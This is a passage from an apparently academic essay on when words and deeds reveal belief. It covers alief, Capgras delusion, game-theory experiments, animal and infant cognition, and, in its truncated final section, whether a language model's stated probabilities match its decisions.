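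The strongest argument for Gendler's account is that it ties belief to evidence. If the staff told the visitor the glass had cracked, she would immediately stop saying it was safe, but no amount of reassurance stops her trembling. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman similarly argues that it would be odd to call someone like Juliet ignorant about race and intelligence, or to try to reform her with more arguments.

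However, people's considered judgements don't always follow the evidence, and their automatic reactions often do. When Schwitzgebel starts parking in a new lot, he eventually heads that way from his office without thinking about it. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, imagines a teenager who says that getting a good job takes little work. He would change his mind if his friends told him he needed internships, but not if his family did. A baseball fielder, by contrast, can't say where the ball will land, but he adjusts his run to what he sees and can get to the right spot.

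The concept of alief explains the glass walkway case better than it explains Juliet's. Trembling is a narrow reaction, and Schwitzgebel agrees that someone who trembles on a glass floor still believes it is solid. Juliet's bias affects which essays she thinks are good and which applicants she thinks are capable. She reaches some of these judgements after a lot of thought, so it seems artificial to count only her explicit views on equality as beliefs.

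### Belief as what guides action

Wilkinson applies Ruth Barcan Marcus's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were the case. He concludes that some Capgras patients don't believe what they say. A man who thinks an impostor has replaced his beloved wife should worry about where she is, but Fred, a Capgras patient, mostly didn't.

Wilkinson gives actions more weight than words because actions involve more risk. Someone who says a bridge over a ravine is safe loses little if they are wrong, while someone who crosses it could die. This view also explains how people can discover what they really believe, and how others can sometimes know it better than they do. If two black students whom Juliet has treated unfairly agree that she doesn't think black people are as clever as white people, they don't seem to be mistaken. The philosopher David Hunter goes further and says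 people like her hold the racist belief, though they wish they didn't.

Wilkinson imagines a person who calls the bridge safe but refuses to cross it, even though crossing would be very useful. But the traveller whose degree of belief is 0.8 does the same and is honest. As Wilkinson notes, hesitating shows a belief that the bridge might break, but the traveller can believe this and still think the bridge is probably safe.

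Actions can also conflict with each other. Wilkinson points out that nobody can perform a single action that succeeds only if the same thing is both true and false. But Fred performed different actions at different times, and at least once he tried to report his wife missing. According to a figure that Wilkinson cites, the delusion leads to violence against the supposed impostor in 18% of cases. He accepts that a patient who desperately called the police about her missing parents would believe what she said. On his view, therefore, some patients believe what they say while others who say the same thing don't. That seems right, but it remains unclear whether Fred believes what he says.

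Fred's behavior also depends on what he wants. A man who believed that his wife had vanished, and was glad of it, might behave much as Fred did. Wilkinson says that Fred loved his wife very much, which makes this unlikely. Without that information, Fred's calm could be evidence about his desires rather than his beliefs.

Other philosophers think the patient's words express a state of mind other than ordinary belief. Delusions resist evidence and often fail to guide action, which is part of why Gregory Currie suggests that they are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. Andy Egan places them between imagination and belief. Wilkinson rejects the idea that each sincere statement must express a particular state of mind. He also thinks that a belief can resist evidence and still be a belief, though a bad one.

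Lisa Bortolotti objects to strict standards for belief in general. She argues that if delusions don't count as beliefs because they lack evidence or don't fully guide action, then many ordinary religious and scientific beliefs don't count either. Wilkinson is willing to revise the everyday concept of belief in this way. That may suit a theory of belief, but it makes ordinary reports of what people believe much less reliable.

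### In between, or both at once

Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer to whether Juliet believes in racial equality. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when it has just printed something. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on it and unstable if a friend wants to print her dissertation. A careful description would give the conditions in which it crashes. Similarly, someone predicting what Juliet will say in a debate can say that she believes in racial equality, and her students can say that she doesn't. In general, she is somewhere between believing it and failing to believe it.

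Schwitzgebel says that Juliet may be extremely confident of racial equality and willing to bet on it at long odds, so her case differs from being half sure. A degree of belief of 0.5 wouldn't fit those bets. No other single number would fit both her bets and her grading, because her bets suggest a much higher degree of belief than her grading does.

Schwitzgebel argues, partly on practical grounds, that sincere judgement is not enough for belief. If it were, people could assure themselves that they respect their students or put their families first without checking how they live. He uses himself as an example, since he says he values family over work but leaves early for the office and comes home late. He thinks the beliefs that matter most morally often take time and effort to change.

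Schwitzgebel's view has a drawback in a case that looks much less serious. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he drives towards it anyway on each of the next two mornings. Looking back, he could naturally say both "I knew the bridge was closed" and "I forgot the bridge was closed". On this view, Ben knew that the bridge was closed but didn't fully believe it. Most philosophers, however, hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Schwitzgebel suggests that knowledge may be like a capacity and belief like a tendency, so that Ben could have one without the other.

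Another possibility is that Juliet has two conflicting beliefs. Schwitzgebel attributes this view to Brie Gertler, though he isn't sure that she fully accepts it. The view is appealing because an observer would say that a person with only Juliet's arguments believed in equality, and that a person with only her everyday reactions didn't. It seems odd that Juliet, who has both the arguments and the reactions, should have neither belief.

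Schwitzgebel finds it confusing to say that Juliet believes both things without saying in which respects she acts on each, and he thinks that once this is specified, the claim that she believes both adds nothing. An access table answers part of this objection because it shows which information guides which task, and so makes predictions. It also avoids a problem for Darrell Rowbottom's suggestion that people like Juliet switch between beliefs. Juliet can have a biased reaction to a student while she is judging the races equal and trying to compensate. A table can have one row for her immediate impressions and another for her considered judgements, and she can use both at once.

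The two descriptions may make the same predictions if they list the same conditions. The conflicting-beliefs view becomes a distinct claim when it adds that each side of Juliet works like a belief, supporting inferences and serving whatever goals she has. Her bias seems to work this way on the hiring committee, where it serves her goal of finding a capable office manager. The visitor's fear on the walkway doesn't seem to work this way.

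### Playing against one's own predictions

Philosophers choose cases where words and deeds clearly disagree, while experimental economists have measured how often they disagree in simple games. The economists ask players how likely an opponent is to make each possible move. They then work out each player's best response to those stated beliefs, which is the move that would earn the player the most on average if the probabilities were right.

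Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play the same game 60 times, each against a fixed opponent. Both players chose green or red. These were the first player's payoffs, in points worth five cents each:

| First player's move | Opponent plays green | Opponent plays red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6 | 3 |
| Red | 3 | 5 |

If q is the first player's degree of belief that the opponent will play green, then

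EU(green) = 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q

EU(red) = 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q

Green is therefore the best response when q is above 0.4. Before each move, the students wrote down their probabilities and earned up to ten cents for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule.

The students' moves were best responses to their stated beliefs almost 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Nyarko and Schotter also tried replacing the stated beliefs with simple forecasts, such as the average of the opponent's earlier moves, but these fitted only about 55% of the students' moves. On the main measure, the stated beliefs predicted the opponent's moves no better than that average did. The students therefore seem to have acted on their own predictions even when better ones were available.

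*Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) found much less agreement. Participants played 14 games in which each player had three possible moves. In the working-paper version of the study, they failed to make the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when predicting than when choosing their own moves.

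A made-up game shows how that could happen. Suppose "up" pays a player 10 if the opponent goes left and nothing if the opponent goes right, while "down" pays 4 either way. A player who doesn't think about the opponent's incentives might treat left and right as equally likely. Up is then worth 5, so the player chooses it. When someone asks for a prediction, the player notices that the opponent earns more by going right and gives that move a probability of 0.9. Given that prediction, up is worth only 1, so the player should have chosen down.

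Pedro Rey-Biel's games also had three moves, but his results were closer to those of Nyarko and Schotter. An earlier version of his study, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, describes 80 students who played ten games in which the two players always shared £12. The students predicted how many of ten opponents would choose each move, rather than giving probabilities for a single opponent. Payoffs were in whole pounds, not an experimental currency. The study suggests that the simpler payoffs, the simpler questions and the type of game may have made students' moves more consistent with their predictions.

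Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* collects results like these and reports their own experiments, in which each participant chose one of four boxes. The table below uses their figures for the earlier studies. The last column corrects for lucky guesses by giving the share of moves that would have to be deliberate best responses if people made all their other moves at random.

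| Experiment | Moves to choose from | Best responses | Expected by chance | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| The same, with beliefs stated first | 3 | 59% | 33% | 39% |
| Rey-Biel, fixed total payoff | 3 | 69% | 33% | 54% |
| Rey-Biel, varying total payoff | 3 | 65% | 33% | 48% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 58% |

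Stated beliefs clearly help an observer predict how people will play. But even where the rate of agreement is highest, occasional slips can't explain all the mismatches, since economists usually assume that people make such errors only 5% to 10% of the time.

### Beliefs that won't stay still

Wolff and Folli suggest that many people don't have a single degree of belief to report. They imagine someone who bets on a football team because its chances seem to be 60%. On the way home, this person thinks about an injured striker and lowers the figure to 33%. Over the next few days, the person keeps changing the estimate without getting any new information.

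In their model, a person has a spread of possible probabilities and draws one at random each time they need to act or answer a question. Suppose there are two options, and a draw favours the wrong one, given the average of the spread, with probability ε. The person's move fits their stated belief if both draws favour the right option or both favour the wrong one. The probability of this is

(1 − ε)² + ε²

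The two agree about 90% of the time if ε is 0.05, but only 68% of the time if ε is 0.2. The person could be sincere in the statement and sensible in the move, but would be using a different number for each.

In the main experiment, 55 participants played 24 rounds. They earned €7 if they chose a different box from the one a randomly selected person had chosen in an earlier study. Before choosing, they saw up to 360 choices from that study, and afterwards they stated how likely the other person was to have chosen each box. Wolff and Folli expected that people with more information would act on their beliefs more consistently, but found no overall relationship.

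They developed the sampling model only after seeing this result. It predicts that information makes people more consistent when it supports their existing view and less consistent when it contradicts it. The results fitted this pattern. When the box a participant considered least likely was also the least popular in the choices they had seen, participants played more consistently if they had more information. Otherwise, they played less consistently if they had more information. Participants were also more consistent when a mistake would have cost them more, but this didn't account for the effect of uncertainty.

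A second experiment tested the model more directly, with predictions made in advance. Wolff and Folli asked 58 new participants for their beliefs twice in each of six rounds, seven seconds apart and with no new information. Thirty of them changed their answer about which box was least likely in at least half of their rounds. The instructions mentioned an interest in whether estimates change, which may have encouraged some people to change theirs. But participants whose move fitted their first answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box again, as one would expect if both kinds of consistency come from having a firm belief.

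In a third experiment, participants rated their own certainty and played more consistently when they felt surer. The effect was small: about 4 percentage points for a typical difference in certainty. Wolff and Folli also excluded 30 of the 110 participants because, in at least half of the rounds, these participants chose the box that was worst according to their own stated beliefs.

Uncertainty seems to matter outside the laboratory too. Suppose an investor divides her savings between stocks and a safe account. A standard formula for the best share to put in stocks is

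share in stocks = (expected return on stocks − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

Suppose the safe return is 2%, the variance of stock returns is 0.04 and an investor's risk aversion is 4. If she expects stocks to return 7%, she should put 31% of her savings in them, and if she expects 9%, she should put in 44%. A more cautious investor, with a risk aversion of 5.6, would also hold 31% if he expected 9%. We couldn't tell from their portfolios alone that he was more optimistic.

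Asking investors what they expect can remove this ambiguity only if they act on their answers. Wolff and Folli describe a study by Drerup, Enke and von Gaudecker (2017), which found that people's stated beliefs predicted whether they owned stocks only if they were fairly certain of those beliefs. Drerup and colleagues suggest that people who stay out of the market rely on other rules, such as following friends' advice, and so never bother to form precise expectations. Wolff and Folli think that uncertainty may also affect people's choices, either because uncertain people make more mistakes or because they avoid stocks for fear of making expensive ones. If an uncertain person says they expect 9% but owns no stocks, an observer would be wrong to take that figure at face value and infer that the person is very cautious.

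### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Suppose a traveller says that a footbridge is safe but then avoids it. An observer can often find out why by changing the situation a little at a time.

The observer can first check whether the stakes explain the disagreement. With the original payoffs, a traveller whose degree of belief is 0.8 could sensibly say that the bridge will probably hold and still refuse to cross, because crossing is worthwhile only above 0.9. If the observer puts a net under the bridge, so that a fall means a loss of 20 instead of 90, the threshold drops to 20 / (10 + 20), or about 0.67, and the same traveller should now cross.

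An insincere traveller might have only a 0.3 degree of belief that the bridge is safe, but call it safe to please a host. This traveller still wouldn't cross with the net in place, since 0.3 is below the new threshold. Asking in private or offering a large enough reward for accuracy should change the answer to "not safe". But as with the partisans who earned money for correct answers, a reward can also make people think again, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the first was a lie.

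Random error has to be studied over repeated trials. Under the softmax rule used earlier, a traveller whose degree of belief is 0.95 should cross but takes the detour 27% of the time. Doubling all the payoffs reduces this to 12%, because more is now at stake. A traveller whose degree of belief is 0.8 should take the detour, and doubling the payoffs raises the rate of doing so from 88% to 98%. If the traveller is instead drawing from a spread of probabilities, doubling the payoffs makes no difference unless it encourages more thought. Such a traveller can be recognised by giving a different probability each time someone asks.

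Reminders can correct habits. If Ben heads for the closed bridge out of habit, a note on the steering wheel should send him the other way, but a larger fine for reaching the barrier won't help if he doesn't think of it. Aliefs are harder to correct with a reminder. Gendler was already thinking about her missing wallet while she searched for it, and Rozin's participants knew that the bottle held sugar. In such cases the observer should change what triggers the reaction, for example by covering the glass or removing the label.

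A reminder may also help someone with a divided belief, as it would have helped the person who went to switch on a computer during a power cut. To distinguish a divided belief from a habit, the observer can give the person a new goal. Suppose Juliet has to choose students quickly for a quiz team and will win a prize if the team does well. If she picks white students over equally good black ones, her bias is guiding her towards something she wants, as a belief would. A habit, such as calling on white students first in class, would give her no reason to choose them for the team. The same test could help with young children, whose gaze and spoken answers sometimes disagree.

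The table sets out what each explanation predicts for someone whose words and actions don't match.

| Cause | If the costs and benefits of the act change | If correct answers earn more | If a reminder draws attention to the relevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different stakes | The act changes when the threshold passes the person's degree of belief | The answer stays the same | Neither changes |
| Insincerity | The act changes in line with the hidden belief, and the answer stays the same | The answer moves towards the hidden belief | Neither changes |
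| Random error | Mismatches become rarer when mistakes cost more | Wrong answers become rarer | Mismatches may become rarer if they came from carelessness |
| Habit | The act stays the same unless the change makes the person stop and think | The answer stays the same | The act comes into line with the answer, though an alief may persist |
| Divided belief | The act changes sensibly, given the information the person uses for that task | The answer stays the same unless the reward prompts the person to use other information | The act comes into line if the reminder makes the information available for that task |

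These changes are hard to separate in practice. Raising the stakes usually makes people pay more attention, so Ben might remember the closure if the fine were large enough. The observer would do better to try the reminder first, without the fine. A reminder can also create a new motive. If Juliet knows someone is watching for bias, she may judge her black students' comments especially generously, and the observer would learn little about how she grades when nobody is watching.

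A single set of beliefs can't explain everything some people say and do. Fred may have acted on one set of beliefs about his wife, Wilma, when he wanted to report her missing and on another at home. An observer could test this by telling him, while he was happily talking to the "double", that someone had news of where Wilma was. If he believed at that moment that she was missing, and he still loved her, he should want to hear it.

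## Animals and infants

Fred, the man who thought his wife had been replaced by a double, could hear news of her and say what he made of it. A chimpanzee or a baby can do neither, so an observer must infer their beliefs from what they choose, where they look, and how long they look or wait. This behavior depends on desires as well as beliefs. An animal that waits a long time for food may be confident that it is coming, or just very hungry.

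Ruth Barcan Marcus, who took belief to be a disposition to act, attributed beliefs to animals and small children. Donald Davidson disagreed, because he thought that a creature must have the concept of belief to believe anything, even that there is food in a bowl, and that only creatures with language have that concept. Many experiments on animals and infants bear on his claim by testing whether a creature without speech can keep track of what it knows, or of what someone else wrongly believes.

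### Davidson's argument

Davidson argued for this in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs the argument in three steps:

- A creature that has desires, hopes or any other attitude to a proposition also has beliefs.
- A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
- A creature that has the concept of a belief has language.

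Davidson used "language" to mean the ability to speak and to understand what others say and think. Dogs lack this ability, so if all three steps hold, they have no beliefs or desires.

Davidson supports the second step with the example of surprise. Someone who thinks there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thinks this requires the man to notice that he believed one thing and that the truth is another, not just to change his mind from "coin" to "no coin". He can't notice this without the idea of a belief that might be false. For the third step, Davidson appeals to what he calls triangulation. Two people who react to the same object, and to each other, can come to see the object as part of a world that doesn't depend on either of them. Davidson thinks they need language for this.

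Roskies sees little reason why triangulation would require words rather than some other joint activity. She also points out that nobody could learn from a companion that there is an outside world without already treating the companion as part of it. Davidson's own method also seems to support attributing beliefs to animals. His interpreter works out beliefs by making sense of behaviour, and would attribute beliefs to a person who never spoke. Much of what animals do makes sense in the same way, and their foraging decisions, for instance, are often close to the best available.

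Her main objection is that "the concept of a belief" can mean several things, and no single meaning makes both the second and the third step true. The phrase might mean understanding that other people can be wrong. Psychologists usually test this with a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, and ask the child where the owner will look for it. Most children answer wrongly until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs, so if they lack the concept, belief doesn't require it. Some psychologists hold that even infants show an understanding of false beliefs in tests that don't use words. If they are right, the concept doesn't require language.

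A defender of Davidson could reply that children may acquire the concept of belief along with their first few years of language, and fail the usual test because it is difficult in other ways, such as requiring them to hold back the answer they know to be true. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, offers some support for this. Her eye-tracking study included 199 toddlers aged 27 months, whose looks distinguished between "know" and "think", with a preference for the speaker who was certain. But this only makes Davidson's second step possible, and gives no reason to think that a child who lacked the concept would lack beliefs.

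The concept might instead be much simpler, a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies argues that infants and monkeys have this grasp because they show surprise. In one experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn put a toy behind a screen while five-month-olds watched, then added a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy. Monkeys also look longer at events that violate their expectations.

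Infants' longer looking is weaker evidence than Roskies suggests. Infants may look longer at something just because it is visually new. Because of this concern, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) compared unexpected events with merely novel ones in a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants. Even when a long look comes from a failed expectation, it needn't involve the thought "I was wrong". A machine could register a difference between a stored picture and its camera image without having that thought. Roskies would say that noticing the mismatch, and trusting the senses over the stored picture, is enough for the simple concept of belief. If Davidson requires more, he needs to explain why a believer must have it, and Roskies finds no such explanation in his papers. She suspects that his argument seems convincing because readers take "the concept of a belief" in a simple sense in the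 second step and in a demanding sense in the third.

### What the dog believes

Davidson also doubted that an animal's belief could have any definite content. In an example he took from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat up a tree, which happens to be a maple. It is not clear whether the dog believes that the cat went up the maple or up the tree. Stephen Stich raised a similar problem in 1979. People who believe that something is a bone usually know that bones come from skeletons and that a plastic copy isn't one. A dog knows neither of these things, so saying that it believes "there is a bone in the garden" seems to credit it with too much, and no other human sentence fits exactly. Stich thought a dog might have states that work much like beliefs, even though we couldn't say what it believes.

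Roskies answers that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, it doesn't follow that only language can provide it. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. In Jerry Fodor's view, thinking uses sentences in the mind, which requires an inner language but not the ability to speak.

An observer can also use the animal's choices to find out which possibilities it distinguishes, without looking for a sentence that states its belief exactly. Suppose the dog barks just as eagerly at the foot of a maple, an oak or a telegraph pole when the cat has climbed it, but runs round the back when the cat has gone behind a wall. When the dog barks up at a tree, its belief rules out the cat being behind the wall but leaves open what kind of tree the cat is in. "The cat is up there" roughly describes that belief. English may have no word for the class of things the dog treats as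 climbable, but an observer can locate the boundary of that class more precisely by testing more objects.

The dog's choices will still give only a coarse map of its beliefs. If it ignores a squirrel in the same maple, it may not have noticed the squirrel, or it may not care about squirrels. Its choices will show that it thinks of one thing in two ways only if the two ways lead to different acts, as they did for Richard's dog, which put down its meat to fetch the reflection. Someone who thinks that belief contents are as finely distinguished as sentences will say that this method misses part of what the dog believes, but it misses much the same part of the beliefs of a human who says nothing.

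Representationalists hold that something inside the dog must carry this content, but it needn't resemble a sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that minds represent things the way maps do. A map that can show the shed north of the kennel can also show the kennel north of the shed, so its parts recombine much as words do. Moving the shed on the map also changes its distance from everything else, without any further inference. Maps are worse than sentences at leaving details unspecified. "There are some bones east of the shed" doesn't specify how many bones there are or exactly where, while a map of the bones would normally have to.

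### Monkeys that decline a memory test

In 2001, Robert Hampton reported an experiment that seems to concern what rhesus monkeys know about their own minds. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. It had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so it couldn't just avoid choices that looked hard. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox that reviews this research, the monkeys' accuracy fell as the delay grew, and they declined tests after long delays.

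A monkey's choice to decline a memory test can be evidence of how confident it is in its answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a preferred food worth 10 to the monkey, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining earns another food worth 6. The monkey should then take the test only if it is more than 60% confident of getting it right. But a monkey could behave this way by learning a rule, such as "decline after a long wait", without any access to its memory.

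Hampton could check for this because on other trials the monkeys had to take the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four pictures to choose from, and that after a certain delay the monkey remembers the right picture on half the trials and guesses on the rest. On forced tests it will be right on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% of trials. A monkey that decides whether to take the test only by the length of the delay will also score 62.5% on the tests it chooses to take after that delay. A monkey that can tell whether it remembers will take the test when it does and score close to 100%.

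Monkeys do better on memory tests they choose to take. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that Hampton's monkeys avoided tests when their memory was poor and performed accurately on the ones they took. In later experiments it describes, monkeys tended to decline when the experimenter had given them no picture to remember, which wouldn't be expected if they were only following a rule about delays. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* extends the result to a harder task, in which monkeys had to remember which of two images had come first. They declined more often when few images had come between the two, and they also made the most errors on those tests. They were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take.

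Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys place something like a bet on their own answers. They showed each monkey six pictures, then a set of nine that included one of the six. After touching the picture it thought it had seen, the monkey chose one of two icons. One icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after mistakes.

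These monkeys may have beliefs about whether they remember. They would then have beliefs about their own minds without language, which Davidson thought impossible. The philosopher Joëlle Proust instead proposes that the ease or difficulty of trying to recall something produces a feeling of confidence or doubt, which guides the choice. On her account, the monkey evaluates its own thinking without representing it as thinking, much as someone at the edge of a stream can feel that a jump is too far without thinking about their muscles.

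Proust's reading predicts the same choices as the richer reading, but doesn't require monkeys to have the concept of a memory or a belief, which they may lack. The opt-out tests are therefore good evidence that a monkey's choices depend on the state of its memory, but much weaker evidence that it has either concept.

### Predicting what a mistaken person will do

Experiments on false belief test for that idea more directly. In 1994, Wendy Clements and Josef Perner published one of the first to compare where children look with what they say. In their story, a mouse leaves some cheese in one place and goes to sleep, and another character moves the cheese. When the mouse was about to come back, the experimenter wondered aloud where it would look, watched the child's eyes, and then asked the child the same question. From around the age of three, many children looked towards the place where the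 mouse had left the cheese but said that the mouse would go to the new place.

In an access table, these children would have one row for looking and another for answering. Many psychologists describe this as the difference between an implicit understanding of belief, which guides behaviour without the child's awareness, and an explicit one, which the child can put into words. But a look is easy to overinterpret, because the child might just associate the mouse with the place where it last had the cheese. In that case, the child does not hold two conflicting beliefs about what the mouse will do.

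Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) seemed to find an understanding of false belief in infants as young as 15 months. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy moved to the other box when she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer if she then reached into the box that held the toy, as though they had expected her to choose the wrong one. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) reported similar expectations in chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes watched films in which a person in an ape suit hid in one of two haystacks, then left while a human actor was away. When the actor came back to search, apes that looked towards either haystack tended to look first at the one where he wrongly believed the person in the suit was hiding.

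Someone who follows the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" would expect all of this. The rule doesn't involve belief or error. It would be useful, and a creature could learn it by watching others.

A more basic problem is that some of the findings on children have failed to replicate. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds look toward the place where a mistaken person will reach before the person reaches. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 160 children, using the original films and following the original procedure as closely as possible. The team included two of the original researchers. Even when the person had no false belief, only about half of the children looked to the right place, which is no better than chance.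 If children don't anticipate the person's action at all, the test can't show whether they understand false beliefs, so this result is more a reason to doubt the method than to doubt children's understanding.

The ManyBabies 2 project, a collaboration between dozens of laboratories, designed a new test and began with an easier question. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people look to different places depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead correctly when they needed to consider only the agent's goal, so this time the method could detect anticipation.

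A journal accepted the study's plan before the results were known, so nobody could adjust the predictions afterwards. Schuwerk and colleagues acknowledge that the toddlers may have understood the difference without showing it in their looks. The study also didn't test false belief, and it measured anticipatory looks rather than the long looks of surprise that Onishi and Baillargeon measured. Still, its results make it harder to rely on infants' looks as proof that they understand belief. Similar caution applies to the ape results, which come from the same kind of measure.

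This weakens one of Roskies's objections to Davidson's argument but not the other. If infants don't understand false belief after all, they aren't evidence that the concept of belief comes before language. But then children spend many more years talking, planning and getting things wrong without the demanding concept of belief, and they plainly believe things throughout.

### Telling a belief from a learned response

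Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, following the magnet takes them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske allowed that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but he didn't credit the bacteria with beliefs. He thought beliefs require many such systems working together, some of them learned. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere would follow its magnet up to the surface, because it has one response and no way to correct it. Behavioural experiments can test whether an animal or infant is more flexible than this.

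One method is to create a situation for which the animal can't already have a rule. Fumihiro Kano, Krupenye and others did this for the ape films in 2019. They gave apes experience with a new kind of barrier that looked solid from a distance. Up close, it was solid for some apes and see-through for others. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an object moved while an actor stood behind such a barrier. Only the apes that knew the barrier as solid looked to where the actor had last seen the object. They had never watched anyone search from behind it, so they couldn't have learned a rule for this situation from others' behaviour. They might still have used a rule about what people have seen, but to apply it they had to work out from their own experience what the actor could see.

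An experimenter can also change what an animal wants without changing its information. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the pellets repulsive to some of the rats by pairing them with illness. When given the lever again, those rats pressed it less than the others. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned from it that pressing now produced something repulsive. They seem to have combined the information that the lever produces pellets with their new distaste for pellets. After much longer training, rats tend to keep pressing despite the distaste, as one would expect from a habit. The same test would have distinguished the soldier's knowledge of the minefield from a habit of turning left.

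A third kind of experiment takes away the reason for a belief. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) did this in five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to Nautilus. They looked for food in boxes. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing a rattle or finding a few crumbs was a weak one. A chimpanzee chose a box after the first clue, then got another and could choose again. The table follows ScienceAlert's account and adds a simple rule that would explain each result except the last.

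| What the chimpanzees met | What they tended to do | A rule that predicts the same |
|---|---|---|
| A strong clue to one box and a weak clue to another, in either order | Stay with the strong clue, or switch to it | Prefer food you have seen to food you have heard |
| The box with the strong clue disappears, leaving one with a weak clue and one with none | Choose the weak clue | Prefer a noise to nothing |
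| A second weak clue, either the same rattle again or the sound of another piece dropping in | Favour the box with the new sound | Prefer the box with more food |
| The first clue turns out to be misleading | Switch more often | None of the above |

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment with 22 chimpanzees. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box that rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In a second version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the new evidence undermined the original clue (p < 0.001). A rule such as "avoid boxes with rubbish in them" would not explain this result, because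 it would treat the stone and the leaf alike.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees have beliefs about where food is and revise them sensibly. Schleihauf and colleagues go further, concluding that chimpanzees evaluate their evidence reflectively. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*).

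A small calculation suggests that it may not be so hard. Suppose that an apple is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, and that there is a 20% chance that box 1 contains a stone. Box 1 rattles. It would certainly do so if the apple were inside, and otherwise only if there were a stone, so

P(apple in box 1 | rattle) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

If the experimenter now takes a stone out of the box, the stone would have made it rattle wherever the apple was. The probability that the apple is in that box returns to 0.5, and the slightest clue in favour of box 2 makes switching the better choice. If the experimenter takes out only a leaf, the noise must have come from the apple. An animal can reason like this using beliefs about apples, stones and noises, without any beliefs about evidence or its own beliefs. Chimpanzees may well reflect as Engelmann supposes, but they would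 choose between the boxes in the same way if they didn't.

The conference abstract also describes an experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box. The chimpanzees could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when they couldn't see what it was. They changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than in the reverse case. This result comes closer to showing a belief about another's knowledge, though the statistical support is much weaker (p = 0.043).

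An experiment with misleading clues can also miss a belief that the subject holds. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs with two human informants. One reliably indicated which screen hid a reward, and the other was right only half the time. Both informants then started using a new action to indicate a screen. A subject who had concluded that the second informant was unreliable should have followed that person less, but *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that neither the children nor the animals treated the two informants differently.

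But if there are only two screens, and the reward is equally likely to be behind either, a pig gains nothing by ignoring an informant who is right half the time, even if it knows how unreliable the informant is. It would have a reason to choose the other screen if the informant were usually wrong, or to choose neither if declining earned a small, certain reward, like the one Hampton offered his monkeys.

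## Whether a language model's answers and decisions fit one belief

An experimenter has to guess what a pig thinks of an informant from the pig's choices, but a language model can both state how likely something is and decide what to do about it. An experimenter can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, so that it has no record of its earlier answers. But nobody knows what a reward would be worth to a model, if anything, so scoring rules lose most of their purpose.

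If a model's preferences are unknown, a decision that seems to contradict the probability it gives may still be consistent with it. A model that gives a patient a 30% chance of heart disease and still diagnoses the disease may be weighting a missed case much more heavily than a false alarm.

### Two tests that need no known utility

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found two conditions that a reported belief must meet whatever the agent's utilities are. They assume only that the agent is near-rational, in the following sense. It takes each act A with some probability λ(A), and it sets these probabilities to maximise

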